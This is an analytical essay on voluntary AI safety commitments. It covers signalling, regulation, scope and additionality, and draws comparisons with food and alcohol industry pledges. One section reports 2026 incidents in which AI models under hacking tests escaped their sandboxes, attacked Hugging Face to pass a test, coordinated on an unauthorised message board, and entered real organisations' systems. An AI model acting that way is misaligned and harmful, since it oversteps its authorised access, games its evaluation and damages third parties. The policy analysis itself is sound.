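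Suppose an AI company gains credit worth 10 units by signing a commitment. A careful developer would lose 4 units by keeping it, because it already does most of the work, and a careless developer would lose 15. Only the careful developer signs, so the public can tell which one is careful. If officials then weaken the text until the losses fall to 1 and 2, both sign and the public can't tell them apart. Something like this may have happened with the White House promises of 2023. Apple and OpenAI both signed, but Apple later scored lowest of the sixteen companies on disclosure and OpenAI highest.

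A careful developer, however, would prefer a demanding promise, because it would set the company apart from its rivals. Some companies might therefore compete to make such promises. They have less reason to do so if their audience can't tell a demanding promise from an easy one. Competition can also make demanding promises too expensive. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (2023) notes that even well-intentioned companies may be unable to afford better practices if their rivals don't adopt them.

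CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, distinguishes four ways in which a signal about AI can be costly:

- **Tying hands:** the sender makes a public commitment and pays a price if it backs down. CSET's examples include public commitments to test AI models.
- **Sunk costs:** the sender pays at the start, for instance by building large testing facilities.
- **Instalment costs:** the sender keeps paying in the future, for instance for continuing verification of its systems.
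- **Reducible costs:** the sender pays at the start but can recover some of the money later, as with investment in models that people can interpret more easily.

Most safety promises made since 2023 commit the developer to future actions. Such a promise is informative only if the developer might later be tempted to break it. A company that promises to publish a report it was going to publish anyway has no such temptation, and it gives up nothing under any of the four headings by making the promise.

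Behaviour that requires a sacrifice is more informative. Anthropic gave up a chance to be first when it held back its first chatbot, Claude, until another company had released a similarly capable product. But a sacrifice alone doesn't make anyone safer, since a developer could spend a fortune just advertising its concern for safety. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* suggests that regulators should look for signals closely tied to robust assurances of good behaviour.

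### Promising enough to forestall a law

For a large company, the most valuable reward for a voluntary promise may be avoiding a law. *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, 2000) models how companies could use voluntary restraint to prevent regulation. It assumes that people have to spend time and money to get a law passed, so they will do it only if the law would improve matters enough to justify the effort.

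Suppose a law would be worth 100 to the public and campaigning for it would cost 30, for a net gain of 70. If the companies voluntarily do slightly more than 70 worth of good, the campaign is no longer worth its cost. The companies avoid the full cost of the law, and the public is slightly better off than if it had campaigned. Maxwell and colleagues identify conditions under which this kind of self-regulation leaves nobody worse off, once the cost of influencing policy is included. But if the campaign would cost 90, the companies need to do only a little over 10 worth of good.

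Maxwell and colleagues tested part of the theory on companies that released toxic chemicals. They used membership in conservation groups as a sign of how likely regulation was. When membership grew, companies reduced their releases, so the threat of regulation had led to a real improvement.

Their theory therefore doesn't predict cosmetic promises. In the numerical example, the companies have to do 70 worth of good, because people will campaign if they get less. Companies that want to forestall a law make cosmetic promises only when outsiders can't see the risk. People can measure how much of a chemical a factory releases, but they have no comparable measure of the risk from an AI model. If the public judges developers by their promises, a developer only has to appear to have done 70 worth of good.

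It is hard to tell whether AI companies' promises have prevented any laws. The promises made in 2023 did not prevent an executive order that year or California's later law. They may have had more effect on how strict the laws are, since the state bills that passed mostly mirrored existing industry practices. Legislators may have copied those practices because the practices seemed sensible, or because nothing stricter could pass.

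*Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Lyon, 2000) instead argues that a government may turn to weak agreements when political opposition has already made a stronger measure, such as an environmental tax, impossible. This fits the recent politics of AI in the United States. If Lyon's account is right, developers' promises did not prevent a strong law, because none was coming.

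Self-regulation can also delay a law without preventing it. *Private Politics and Public Regulation*, a study of how activists, companies and regulators interact, finds that the possibility of self-regulation saves administrative costs but leads to delays. A delay of a year or two matters more in AI than in most industries, because the models a law would cover may be far more capable by the time it passes.

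### Innocent explanations

A developer might make easy promises even if it isn't seeking credit for little effort. One reason is that the science of measuring AI risk is young, so a developer that wanted to promise a level of risk would struggle to write the promise down. Ordinary companies have a milder version of this problem. Gibbons and Kaplan describe an employee's total contribution as too nuanced for an auditor or a court to verify, which is why formal pay contracts use simpler measures.

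The immaturity of AI science explains why developers promise activities, but not why they would choose the cheaper ones. Companies have protected valuable data from thieves for decades, and the methods are well understood. Yet AI companies scored lowest on their White House promise to protect model weights. Secrecy may explain some of the low score, but immature science explains little of it.

Lawyers are another likely influence. A company that breaks a public promise may face bad press or a lawsuit, so its lawyers will prefer wording the company is sure it can satisfy. "We will test every model" is safer for the company than "no model will help a novice make a weapon", because one determined user could make the second statement false. A cautious lawyer could turn a sincere executive's ambitious promise into a modest one. Lawyers have much less reason, however, to object to an expensive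 promise that the company is sure to be able to keep, such as spending $50 million a year on outside testing.

It also helps if a promise is easy to check, because a regulator can't enforce it without being able to tell when the company has broken it. A company that wants people to trust it should likewise offer something they can check. Rewarding a measurable activity sometimes works very well. Gibbons cites a study by Edward Lazear of a firm that stopped paying its car windscreen installers a salary and paid them for each windscreen instead. Output rose, partly because people worked harder and partly because the new pay attracted workers who did well under it. But the number of windscreens installed is close to what the firm wanted to measure, while the number of safety reports may be a much less accurate measure of safety.

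The most direct evidence against the argument is that some developers have made demanding promises. OpenAI promised computing power for safety research, and the Seoul signers promised to withhold models that remain too risky. Anthropic committed to pausing development in some circumstances, although it dropped that commitment in February 2026. A company that cared only about easy credit would probably not have made any of these promises. It might have done so if it expected to get the credit at once and never fully keep the promise, as may have happened at OpenAI.

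A simpler explanation is that people who run AI companies have several motives, and some care about safety even when nobody is watching. Economic theory allows for this. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, consider investors who want both profit and a good effect on society, when profit is easier to measure. The investors may do best to appoint a manager who cares more about society than they do, because the manager's values offset the financial incentive to favor profit. An AI company led by such a person could publish reports for the credit and still do the security work that earns none. Outsiders would find it hard to tell that company from one that only published reports.

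Joint promises can be weak even if no company wants them to be. If sixteen companies must agree to the same text, it can't require more than the least willing of them will accept. The government could leave that company out, but would then have fewer signers to announce. The companies also have a reason to want everyone included, since Malhotra and colleagues found that voluntary programmes reduced demand for regulation most when the whole industry joined.

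### Evidence that would separate the explanations

Internal documents would be the best evidence of a deliberate choice. A regulator could look for earlier drafts of a promise and the company's reasons for changing them. If executives removed a demanding clause because nobody knew how to measure compliance, that would support the innocent explanation. It would count against them if they removed it because it was expensive and then noted that the weaker version would get the same press coverage.

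Without documents, a researcher could compare promises that are equally easy to check but differ in cost. For example, confirming from invoices that a company spent $50 million on outside testing is about as easy as confirming that it published a report. If developers regularly made the cheap promise and avoided the expensive one, neither the young science nor legal caution would explain it. The scores for the White House promises don't allow this comparison, because the costly promises were often also the least visible.

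The timing of promises could also help distinguish these explanations. If developers make promises to forestall laws, those promises should become more demanding when a strict bill has a good chance of passing, and less demanding when the bill fails. If the main obstacle is measurement, promises should improve as tests improve, whatever happens in legislatures. Maxwell and colleagues studied a similar question using data on group membership and toxic releases. A study of AI would need a consistent way to score how demanding each promise was, and it would have only a few years of data.

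A company's response to bills that would make its promises compulsory can also show why it made them. A developer that intends to keep a costly promise should lose little from such a law, and may gain from it, because its rivals would have to bear the same cost. If it instead cites the promise as a reason no law is needed, it probably values the promise at least partly as a substitute for one. A regulator would have to read the company's reasons, since it might object to something else in the bill, such as the size of the penalties. Regulators seldom see a company's drafts, but they can often read what it has told legislators.

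## What a promise leaves outside its scope

A developer can also make a promise cheaper by limiting what it covers. The scope of a commitment is the set of models, activities, harms and people that it covers. A developer can keep a promise perfectly and still do nothing about a danger outside its scope. A regulator can find most of the limits by asking four questions:

1. Which models does the promise cover? It may leave out older, weaker or more specialised ones.
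2. Which stages does it cover? A developer trains a model, often uses it inside the company, and may later release it. Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company, before or without public release.
3. Which harms does it cover? A promise about biological weapons does nothing about fraud.
4. Which attackers does it cover? Security that keeps out a lone criminal may not keep out a foreign intelligence agency.

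Several small limits can add up to a large one. Suppose a promise covers 80% of the risk on each of the four questions, and the limits are independent of each other. It then covers 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of the risk. A safeguard that halves the covered part lowers the total risk by about 20%. If half of the harm it prevents then moves somewhere the promise doesn't cover, the total falls by only about 10%.

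### Limits in the 2023 commitments

In the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), the AI companies' promises about particular models cover only those above the "current industry frontier", so the companies did not promise to test the models people were already using.

CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out that the commitments also seemed to leave out narrow-purpose systems. A model built only to design proteins, for example, might be dangerous if misused without being more powerful than GPT-4 "overall". It is also unclear whether the frontier stays where it was in July 2023, which would bring more models into scope every year, or rises with each new release, so that only the most powerful model on the market is ever covered. The phrase "currently released models" fits the first reading better.

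Most of the promises about models begin at release. The companies agreed to red-team "all major public releases" within scope and to publish reports on significant ones. They agreed to label content only from systems that the public can use. A company could train a model, use it internally for a year and never test it, without breaking any of these promises. The promise to protect weights, however, applies specifically to unreleased models.

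The most obvious harm left out comes from written text, which the promise on watermarks and labels doesn't cover. Ee and O'Brien noted that the White House had described the aim more broadly in its announcement, as helping users "know when content is AI generated", and that text disinformation could remain a problem. They also acknowledged that watermarking text is technically difficult. The promise also exempts some sound and images, including anything easy to distinguish from reality and the default voices of AI assistants.

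The red-teaming promise lists more harms, but its clause on hacking mostly concerns models that help a person attack a computer system. The promise doesn't mention models that attack one on their own initiative, although a company could test for this under the clause on the effects of tool use.

The promise to protect weights requires a programme for detecting disloyal staff that is "consistent with" how the company protects its most valuable trade secrets, but it doesn't name any attackers. A company that protects its secrets badly could keep the promise by protecting its weights just as badly. The promise also doesn't cover weights that a company chooses to publish. Ee and O'Brien observed that the companies said they would release weights "only when intended" but didn't explain how they would decide. Meta could keep that promise while letting anyone, including attackers, download the weights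 of some of its models.

### Why safeguards at release can come too late

Many safeguards are designed to stop customers from misusing a model, so it makes sense to add them just before release. But before then, a thief could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or the model could do something dangerous by itself. The last of these was a minor concern when models only answered questions. It matters much more now that developers run them as agents, which can use software and work for days without supervision.

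Tests of dangerous abilities can make the exposure worse. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for testing a version of the model that rarely refuses requests on safety grounds. This is sensible, since a determined attacker may get around refusals and the company needs to know what the model could then do. But the developer then keeps its promise to test by running a very capable model with some of its safeguards turned off.

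A developer may build some models only for research or to help train other models, and never release them. A promise to add safeguards "before release" doesn't require the developer to add any to these models.

### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models ran in isolated environments with fewer safeguards than the company's public products. They exploited flaws in OpenAI's systems to reach the internet, then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data, to look for ways to pass the test. The main model responsible was a research prototype that OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release.

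METR investigated and found that roughly 700 OpenAI agents had attacked Hugging Face over six days (Washington Examiner, *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*, 2026). About 1,200 agents had exchanged messages and files on a message board that OpenAI had not authorised.

OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to search about 141,000 runs of its own hacking tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (30 July 2026) reported that Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations after reaching the internet from an outside company's test environment. Axios, in *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026), attributed the internet connection to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner. One of the three models was again an internal research model that Anthropic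 did not plan to release generally. In August Anthropic found a fourth incident that its first search had missed. It dated from January 2026 and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

Anthropic deliberately turned off the models' cyber safeguards for the three tests it reported in July, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). The safeguards were also deliberately off in a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the live internet. In that test, the testers had intentionally given the model internet access.

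### Which promises applied

The 2023 promises did little to prevent these incidents. They required companies to test for hacking ability, which OpenAI and Anthropic were doing. Their frontier safety frameworks were more relevant. The table shows the main promises in OpenAI's framework of April 2025 and in the policy Anthropic had in force in January 2026, when its earliest known incident occurred.

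| Promise | When it takes effect | Did it apply to the hacking tests? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: safeguards against misuse | Before external deployment of a "High" model | No, the tests were internal |
| OpenAI: safeguards against misalignment | For "large-scale internal deployment" of a "High" model | Only if a test counts as deployment |
| OpenAI: security controls | During development of a "High" model | Yes |
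| OpenAI: halt to development | When a model reaches "Critical" | Not on OpenAI's ratings |
| Anthropic: safeguards against misuse | When a model could significantly help novices obtain weapons of mass destruction | Not to hacking |
| Anthropic: written case that misalignment risks are acceptable | When a model could replace an entry-level researcher | Not on Anthropic's assessment |
| Anthropic: study of models' hacking ability | Continuously | Yes, but it required no particular safeguards |

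OpenAI had foreseen this kind of harm, warning in its framework that a model able to get past the company's sandboxes and monitoring could undermine its efforts to control every other risk. It therefore promised safeguards against misalignment, but only for large-scale internal deployment. Running more than a thousand agents for days is large-scale by most standards, but OpenAI could answer that it was testing the models and had not deployed them.

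Critics had already disputed the scope of this promise in February, when they accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without the required protections, as Nolan (2026) recalls in *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean...*. OpenAI replied that the protections were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods, and said this model had not shown it. That defence would be hard to use for the models that attacked Hugging Face. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, told Nolan that the model "clearly has long-range autonomy, so where are the safeguards now".

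Several experts also thought the model had reached "Critical", the level at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. A model can reach it by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems without human help. Johnson believed the model qualified on a plain reading, but conceded that the flaws it used might not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. In September it described a different model, Astra, as the first it had designated "Critical".

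Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) did cover internal use and safety testing. It required access controls and monitoring for both once a model reached the relevant threshold, but the company explained in *Activating ASL3 protections* that these safeguards focused on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The policy had no threshold for hacking; Anthropic promised only to keep assessing the risk and consider measures such as restricted access. Anthropic had also promised to make a written case that it had reduced the risks from misaligned models, but it judged that Opus 4.6 was not yet capable enough to require one.

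Some of what went wrong was within the scope of OpenAI's promises. Its promise of security controls covered development, and the company had tested its sandbox, but the models escaped by combining flaws that nobody had known about.

Even so, OpenAI already had safeguards that would probably have helped. When it later reran the same hacking test with the instructions and software it uses for ChatGPT, its models were over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure. It was also already using automated monitors to read models' reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work, but not during these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors after the incident, when it knew what to look for. But it suggests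 that extending existing safeguards to these tests could have reduced the risk substantially.

OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in training or evaluation. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was also rewriting its framework and introducing safeguards earlier in development. Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026) reported that the White House accord of September 2026 covers training as well as deployment and includes a clause on models that hack in unintended ways.

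### The attackers Anthropic excluded in May 2025

Anthropic's policy also limited which attackers it covered, and the company changed that limit at a sensitive moment. The third of the policy's safeguard levels, ASL-3, included a standard for securing the weights of models that could significantly help novices obtain weapons of mass destruction.

The standard covered criminal hackers, terrorists, corporate espionage teams, most employees and untargeted attacks by governments. It did not cover state programmes that specifically targeted Anthropic, nor did it cover about ten other groups with comparable resources. Anthropic reasoned that a model at this level would not make these attackers much more dangerous. That argument is fairly convincing for biological weapons, since a government with its own weapons scientists has little need for help meant for novices. It is weaker for hacking, where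 the policy had no threshold and a government might find a stolen model very useful.

On 14 May 2025, Anthropic narrowed the standard further. Until then, the only insiders it had explicitly excluded were "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", meaning skilled employees working for a foreign government. The new version excluded every state-compromised insider and every "sophisticated" one. Any insider who had access to systems that process model weights, or could request temporary access, counted as sophisticated. About a week later, Anthropic announced that it was applying ASL-3 safeguards to a model for the first time.

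Critics objected that Anthropic had not explained which systems "process model weights", so the exclusion might cover a large share of its technical staff. Outside hackers often get in by taking over an employee's account, so weaker protection against insiders could also weaken protection against the criminals who remained in scope. Critics also suspected that Anthropic had been unable to meet the old standard, because it lowered the standard just before it applied. Public evidence doesn't show whether they were right. The company may have met the old standard through temporary measures, for example.

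Anthropic (2026) called the change a "minor revision". In the policy's change log, it argued that novices would be more likely to get dangerous help through a jailbreak that works for everyone than through a stolen model, and that few employees were capable of theft. For models that automate AI research, the policy's other main concern, Anthropic mostly worried that a model would sabotage the company's work from inside, which better protection against theft would not prevent.

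This argument has some merit, but a thief who posted the weights online would also give dangerous help to anyone with the hardware to run the model. Critics added that a model able to speed up AI research would be worth stealing for that alone, and that a less careful developer might then use it.

People still disagreed about how far the new exclusion extended. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argued that the company had promised to resist corporate espionage teams, including those at the firms whose data centres hold its models, and probably could not. An Anthropic employee replied that the commitment did not cover this threat, because people with authorised access at those firms also counted as insiders. The critic had understood "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own employees, and estimated that the company's reading excluded 2,000 to 3,000 people, when readers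 of the policy would have expected 50 to 100.

The narrower promise still mattered if Anthropic kept it, because it required protection against most of the people likely to attempt a theft. It offered much less protection against an employee with access to the weights. Anthropic listed the attackers it excluded, which the White House promise on weights does not do, and published its reasons, so outsiders could at least argue about whether the exclusions were justified.

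### When a narrow promise is better

A developer could reply that every useful promise has limits, and that a promise to prevent all harm would be worthless. One of the 2023 commitments, "working to proactively manage the risks of AI", supports this view. It covers every model, stage, harm and attacker, but it is so vague that nobody could show that a company had broken it.

Narrow promises have led developers to do specific things. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Anthropic reports that it built increasingly accurate filters for dangerous requests and answers to comply with its ASL-3 deployment standard. The standard was mainly about chemical and biological weapons in the hands of people with modest resources, which gave the company a definite problem to work on.

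OpenAI's promise about "Critical" models is narrow in one respect, since it applies only to models with extreme abilities, but it covers development as well as release. In August 2026 the company announced that Astra might have reached that level in cybersecurity, and it confirmed the rating in September in *Path to Astra* (2026). It paused training for two weeks on models meant for release and kept its largest planned training run on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) noted that the framework had committed the company to a pause, and that OpenAI had never before paused parts of its development over safety concerns.

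OpenAI continued some smaller-scale training, so the pause fell short of the complete halt that the framework seems to describe. The company might also have paused without the promise, given what had just happened at Hugging Face. But outsiders could compare its conduct with a written rule, which they could not have done if it had promised only to be careful.

In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy with a version that relies more on published safety goals and risk reports. Holden Karnofsky, who advocated the change, maintains that specific commitments were a mistake and that aspirational goals work better, according to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. This view is understandable, because a detailed rule written in 2023 can require the wrong safeguard in 2026. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks the new policy leaves almost nothing binding on release decisions,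 because Anthropic promises to make a good argument and also decides what counts as one.

A narrow promise is a problem only when it leaves out a large part of the risk the developer says it addresses, and no other promise or law covers that part. Labels on images are a reasonable response to fake photographs but a poor one to AI disinformation in general, especially since a propagandist worried about the labels can switch to text.

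The same test applies to the stages of development that a promise covers. A promise to add safeguards before release is adequate if the only danger is misuse by customers, or if the developer has a separate promise for testing and internal use. It does not adequately address the danger of models acting on their own, because that danger begins as soon as a developer gives a capable model access to tools, which may happen before release.

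A developer may have a good reason to limit what a promise covers, such as the difficulty of watermarking text. That reason can excuse the developer, but the uncovered risk remains, and a regulator would have to find another way to reduce it.

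## What would have happened without the promise

A promise can cover every model, stage and harm that matters and still change nothing if the developer would have done the promised work anyway. Additionality is the part of a promised change that would not have happened without the promise. To measure it, a regulator needs a counterfactual, an estimate of what would have happened if nobody had promised anything.

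The effect of a promise is the reduction achieved minus the reduction that would have happened anyway. Suppose an industry promises to cut a harm by 100 units over five years, when the existing trend would have cut it by 80. Keeping the promise adds 20, although the companies can truthfully announce a cut of 100. If the trend would have cut the harm by 110, they could keep the promise while reducing the harm more slowly than before.

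A small error in estimating the trend causes a much larger error in estimating what the promise added. If the regulator knows only that the trend would have delivered between 70 and 90 units, the promise added between 10 and 30. An error of about 12% in the first estimate causes an error of 50% in the second.

Food companies were making promises of this kind long before AI developers were, and public health researchers have studied two sets of them closely.

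### England's Public Health Responsibility Deal

England's Department of Health launched the Public Health Responsibility Deal in March 2011. Companies and other organisations signed voluntary pledges on food, alcohol, physical activity and health at work. Andrew Lansley, then the health secretary, said it would secure "more progress, more quickly, with less cost than legislation". By April 2015, 781 organisations had joined.

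Most signers filed a delivery plan that described what they would do. Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2015), in *Has a public-private partnership resulted in action on healthier diets in England?*, used these plans to judge which actions the Deal had brought about. Two researchers read each plan separately and agreed on a code, with a third to settle disputes. The paper illustrates the codes with invented examples. A company that planned to put 10% more vegetables in its dishes by a set date was probably responding to the Deal. One that had already cut saturated fat in 80% of its products, and planned to do the same for the rest, was possibly responding to it. One that had been reducing calories "for years" was not responding to it.

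Knai, Petticrew and colleagues, in *The Public Health Responsibility Deal*, applied the same codes to four of the alcohol pledges.

| Did the Deal bring about the action? | Food pledges | Alcohol pledges |
|---|---|---|
| Probably | 82 (26%) | 49 (11%) |
| Possibly | 116 (37%) | 104 (24%) |
| No, it was already done or under way | 114 (37%) | 279 (65%) |
| Total | 312 | 432 |

Even if every action rated "possibly" due to the Deal was in fact due to it, the Deal would have brought about only 63% of the food actions and 35% of the alcohol actions. The true shares may be lower, because the researchers took the companies' plans at face value. Some companies may also have undersold their efforts, but Knai and colleagues thought this unlikely, since companies that had chosen to join had good reason to present their efforts well.

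For the salt and alcohol labelling pledges, the overlap came from earlier programmes and agreements. Nearly half the signers of the salt pledge planned to change their recipes, and the researchers judged that the Deal had motivated none of them. The Food Standards Agency, a government body, had been running a salt programme since the early 2000s. Knai and colleagues credit that programme with a 16% fall in average salt intake. It was also partly voluntary, so the trouble with the later pledge was not simply that it was voluntary. The alcohol industry had agreed in 2007 to put health information on its labels, and had largely done so before it made the same promise again.

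The pledge to reduce the amount of alcohol on sale did better. The researchers judged that the Deal had probably caused 36% of the actions taken under this pledge, and possibly another 43%. But by 2014 more signers were launching new low-alcohol drinks than removing alcohol from existing ones. A new drink reduces alcohol consumption only if people buy it instead of a stronger one.

Knai and colleagues also compared the food pledges with 17 reviews of what improves people's diets. The most effective measures were changes to prices, limits on marketing and cuts in sugar. The pledges did not limit marketing or set a specific target for sugar, and they mentioned prices only for fruit and vegetables. Many signers instead promised information, such as calorie counts on menus, but the stronger reviews found that these counts did not reduce the calories people ordered. If half of the actions that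 the Deal probably brought about were effective, only about one food action in eight would have been both new and effective.

People who took part gave similar accounts. Knai, Petticrew and colleagues (2018) looked back at the whole programme in *The Public Health Responsibility Deal* and quoted a business informant who expected a long list of pledges, of which "99% of them will be what people are doing, anyway". The researchers concluded that companies had kept their costs down by pledging things they already did or had planned. Industry representatives held 16 of the 21 seats on the group that oversaw the Deal, which may help explain why companies could make such pledges.

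A simple before-and-after comparison would have missed most of this. One of the food pledges concerned trans fats, which raise the risk of heart disease. *The Effectiveness of Partnerships With Commercial Actors to Improve Food Environments* (Blanchard, Bridge and colleagues, 2025) describes a study in which the share of adults eating more than the recommended limit fell from 57% before the Deal to 2.5% afterwards. But the later data came from the Deal's first twelve months, and 91% of the 90 organisations that signed the pledge had already removed trans fats, or begun to, when it started.

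### The promise to remove 1.5 trillion calories

In the United States, sixteen large food companies, including Coca-Cola, Kellogg and PepsiCo, formed the Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation in October 2009. They promised that together they would sell 1 trillion fewer calories by 2012 than in 2007, and 1.5 trillion fewer by 2015.

Ng, Slining and Popkin (2014), in *The Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation Pledge*, found that the companies had far exceeded both targets by 2012. Their sales had fallen by 6.4 trillion calories (10.6%), or 78 calories per person per day. The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, which paid for the evaluation, announced the result in *Food Industry Leaders Finding Ways to Help Solve Nation's Obesity Epidemic* (2014) and put the excess over the 2015 target at "more than 400 percent". (The reduction was a little over four times the target, so the excess was about 327%.)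 In 2016 the Partnership for a Healthier America gave the companies' foundation an award for its work. The Partnership's programme page, *Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation*, repeats the 400 percent figure.

The target was modest, however. The companies had sold 60.4 trillion calories in 2007, according to the evaluators' research group, the Global Food Research Program (2014), so they had promised a cut of about 2.5% over eight years. They had also chosen to measure the cut from 2007, two years before they made the promise, so any fall in sales during 2008 counted towards the target.

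Ng and Popkin (2014), in *The Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation Pledge*, asked what American households with children would have bought without the pledge. They used purchase records from 2000 to 2007 to estimate a trend for each group of brands, allowing for food prices, the recession and changes in the population. They then projected the trends to 2012 and compared them with actual purchases.

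Calories from the sixteen companies' products had been falling well before the promise. After 2007 they kept falling, but more slowly than the earlier trend predicted. If the companies had stayed on that trend, each person in these households would have been buying 42 fewer calories a day from them by 2012. Purchases from companies that had not made the promise fell faster than predicted.

Taken literally, the estimate implies that calories fell by 42 less than they would have without the promise. The promise itself probably didn't slow the decline. Calories couldn't keep falling forever, and the companies may already have made the easiest cuts. Blanchard and colleagues also note that Ng and Popkin began their "after" period in 2008, before the companies had announced anything, which makes the comparison less clear. But there is no sign in the data that the promise sped up the decline.

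Companies that don't sign a promise are a fair comparison only if they were on a similar path beforehand. Other national brands were not, because the sixteen companies' calories had been falling fastest even before the promise. The sixteen companies' sales fell by 78 calories per person per day, while sales of the other brands fell by only 11. Using the other brands as the counterfactual would give a much more flattering answer, crediting the promise with a reduction of 67 calories.

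Dariush Mozaffarian, a nutrition scientist whose commentary appears in Food Politics' *The food industry's trillion calorie reduction challenge evaluated* (2014), thought the companies had known about the trend when they made the promise. He called the promise a "sham" that "merely reflected ongoing trends". Ng and Popkin's data support the claim that it reflected ongoing trends, but they can't show what the companies knew.

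The same research group found a similar pattern at Walmart, which announced a plan in 2011 to help its customers buy healthier food. According to the Global Food Research Program's *Healthy Weight Commitment Foundation’s Marketplace Pledge*, the packaged food people bought there became healthier, but no faster than expected from earlier trends.

### What the White House signers were already doing

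Several observers suspected at the time that the White House commitments of July 2023 had the same weakness. A news report carried in AllSides' *White House Says Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft Agree to AI Safeguards* (2023) said they largely reflected practices the companies had already adopted or promised. The law firm Slaughter and May pointed out that the companies already tested their models before release and several published some information about them.

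The companies' own announcements from before and after the promise make a rough comparison possible.

| Promise | What the first seven signers did before July 2023 | What changed afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Test models before release | OpenAI had more than 50 outside experts test GPT-4 | In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute test their models |
| Share safety information | Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft had helped found the Partnership on AI in 2016 | Four of the seven launched the Frontier Model Forum within days, and Amazon and Meta joined later |
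| Protect model weights | They disclosed little. Weights that Meta had shared with researchers leaked in March 2023 | Anthropic published security standards in September 2023, but most of the others still disclosed little |
| Reward people who find flaws | Google, Meta and Microsoft had run bug bounties for about a decade or longer, and OpenAI started one in April 2023 | Google and Microsoft extended theirs to AI products in October 2023, and Anthropic began paying for jailbreaks in 2024 |
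| Label AI-generated content | Google and Microsoft had announced labels for AI-generated images in May 2023 | Google launched a watermark in August 2023, and OpenAI began labelling images in the file data in February 2024 |
| Publish reports on models | OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta published reports on their main models | The practice continued, with some delays and gaps |
| Research harms to society | Several had research teams, and OpenAI had announced its Superalignment team earlier in July | Four of them helped set up a $10 million research fund in October 2023, and OpenAI disbanded Superalignment in 2024 |
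| Build AI for large problems | Google DeepMind had released AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | Work of this kind continued |

The promises to publish reports and to build AI for large problems probably changed the least. The leading companies were already doing both, and they had scientific and commercial reasons to continue. They were already researching harms to society, too. The $10 million fund was new, but it was small for such large companies.

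The companies did something new on testing, labels and bounties after July 2023, and the promise may have helped, but it is hard to say how much. Google and Microsoft had announced their image labels two months earlier, so they would probably have introduced some kind of label anyway. The testing agreements were with the US AI Safety Institute, which did not exist when the companies made their promise. Another likely cause of these agreements is President Biden's executive order of October 2023, and Brookings' *One year later, how has the White House AI executive order delivered* discusses them in its review of the order. A year after the promise, Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What’s changed?* (2024) noted more red-teaming and watermarking, but found it unclear what the commitments themselves had changed.

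The Frontier Model Forum is the best candidate for something that wouldn't have happened without the promise. The White House commitments included setting up or joining a body of this kind. The four founders announced the Forum five days after they signed, so they must have been planning it while they negotiated the text. They might have had the idea on their own, or they might have been preparing to keep a promise they knew they would make. Even if they created the Forum because of the promise, its effect on risk depends on what the members tell one another, which outsiders mostly can't see.

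There is too little public information to judge the case of model weights. Anthropic's standards were new and specific, but the company published them as part of its own framework and might have done so without the White House.

By the standards that Knai and colleagues applied to food companies, two or three of the eight promises would count as existing practice, four as possible additions, and one could not be classified. None would clearly count as a result of the promise. This judgment covers only the leading companies. A company that signed later and had no safety programme may have had more to change.

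### The case for writing down what companies already do

A defender of the commitments could accept all of this and still think them useful. Companies drop good practices when money is short or a rival is about to release something. A public promise helps outsiders notice when a company drops a practice, so the company may keep it. The promise may also oblige less careful companies to adopt the leaders' practices.

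The argument about backsliding is sound in principle, because a company's current practice isn't always a good guide to what it would have done later. Suppose a safeguard lowers a risk by 50 units, and there is a 20% chance the company would drop it within three years. If a promise reduces that chance to 5%, it lowers the expected risk by 15% of 50, or 7.5 units, even though nothing changes on the day the company signs. This is additionality too, but it is much less than the 50 units the company might claim.

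There are signs that this works in AI. In March 2025 Google released an early version of its Gemini 2.5 Pro model and published no safety report on it for about three weeks. Critics could point to Google's promises to publish such reports, and sixty British parliamentarians later accused the company of breaking the commitments it had made in Seoul. Without a promise, they could have complained only that Google had been less open than before. It is less clear whether the criticism changed what Google did.

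However, outsiders can see backsliding only if somebody collects the information. Among alcohol signers whose plans the Responsibility Deal had probably or possibly influenced, the share that filed a progress report fell from 92% in 2013 to 75% in 2014. About 14% of the 2014 reports repeated the previous year's text word for word. The department had also weakened its questions. In 2012 it asked signers of the labelling pledge eight quantitative questions about their progress, but in 2013 it asked only for a description. Wang and colleagues found that nobody had set up a way to monitor the White House commitments or to tell the public how the companies were carrying them out.

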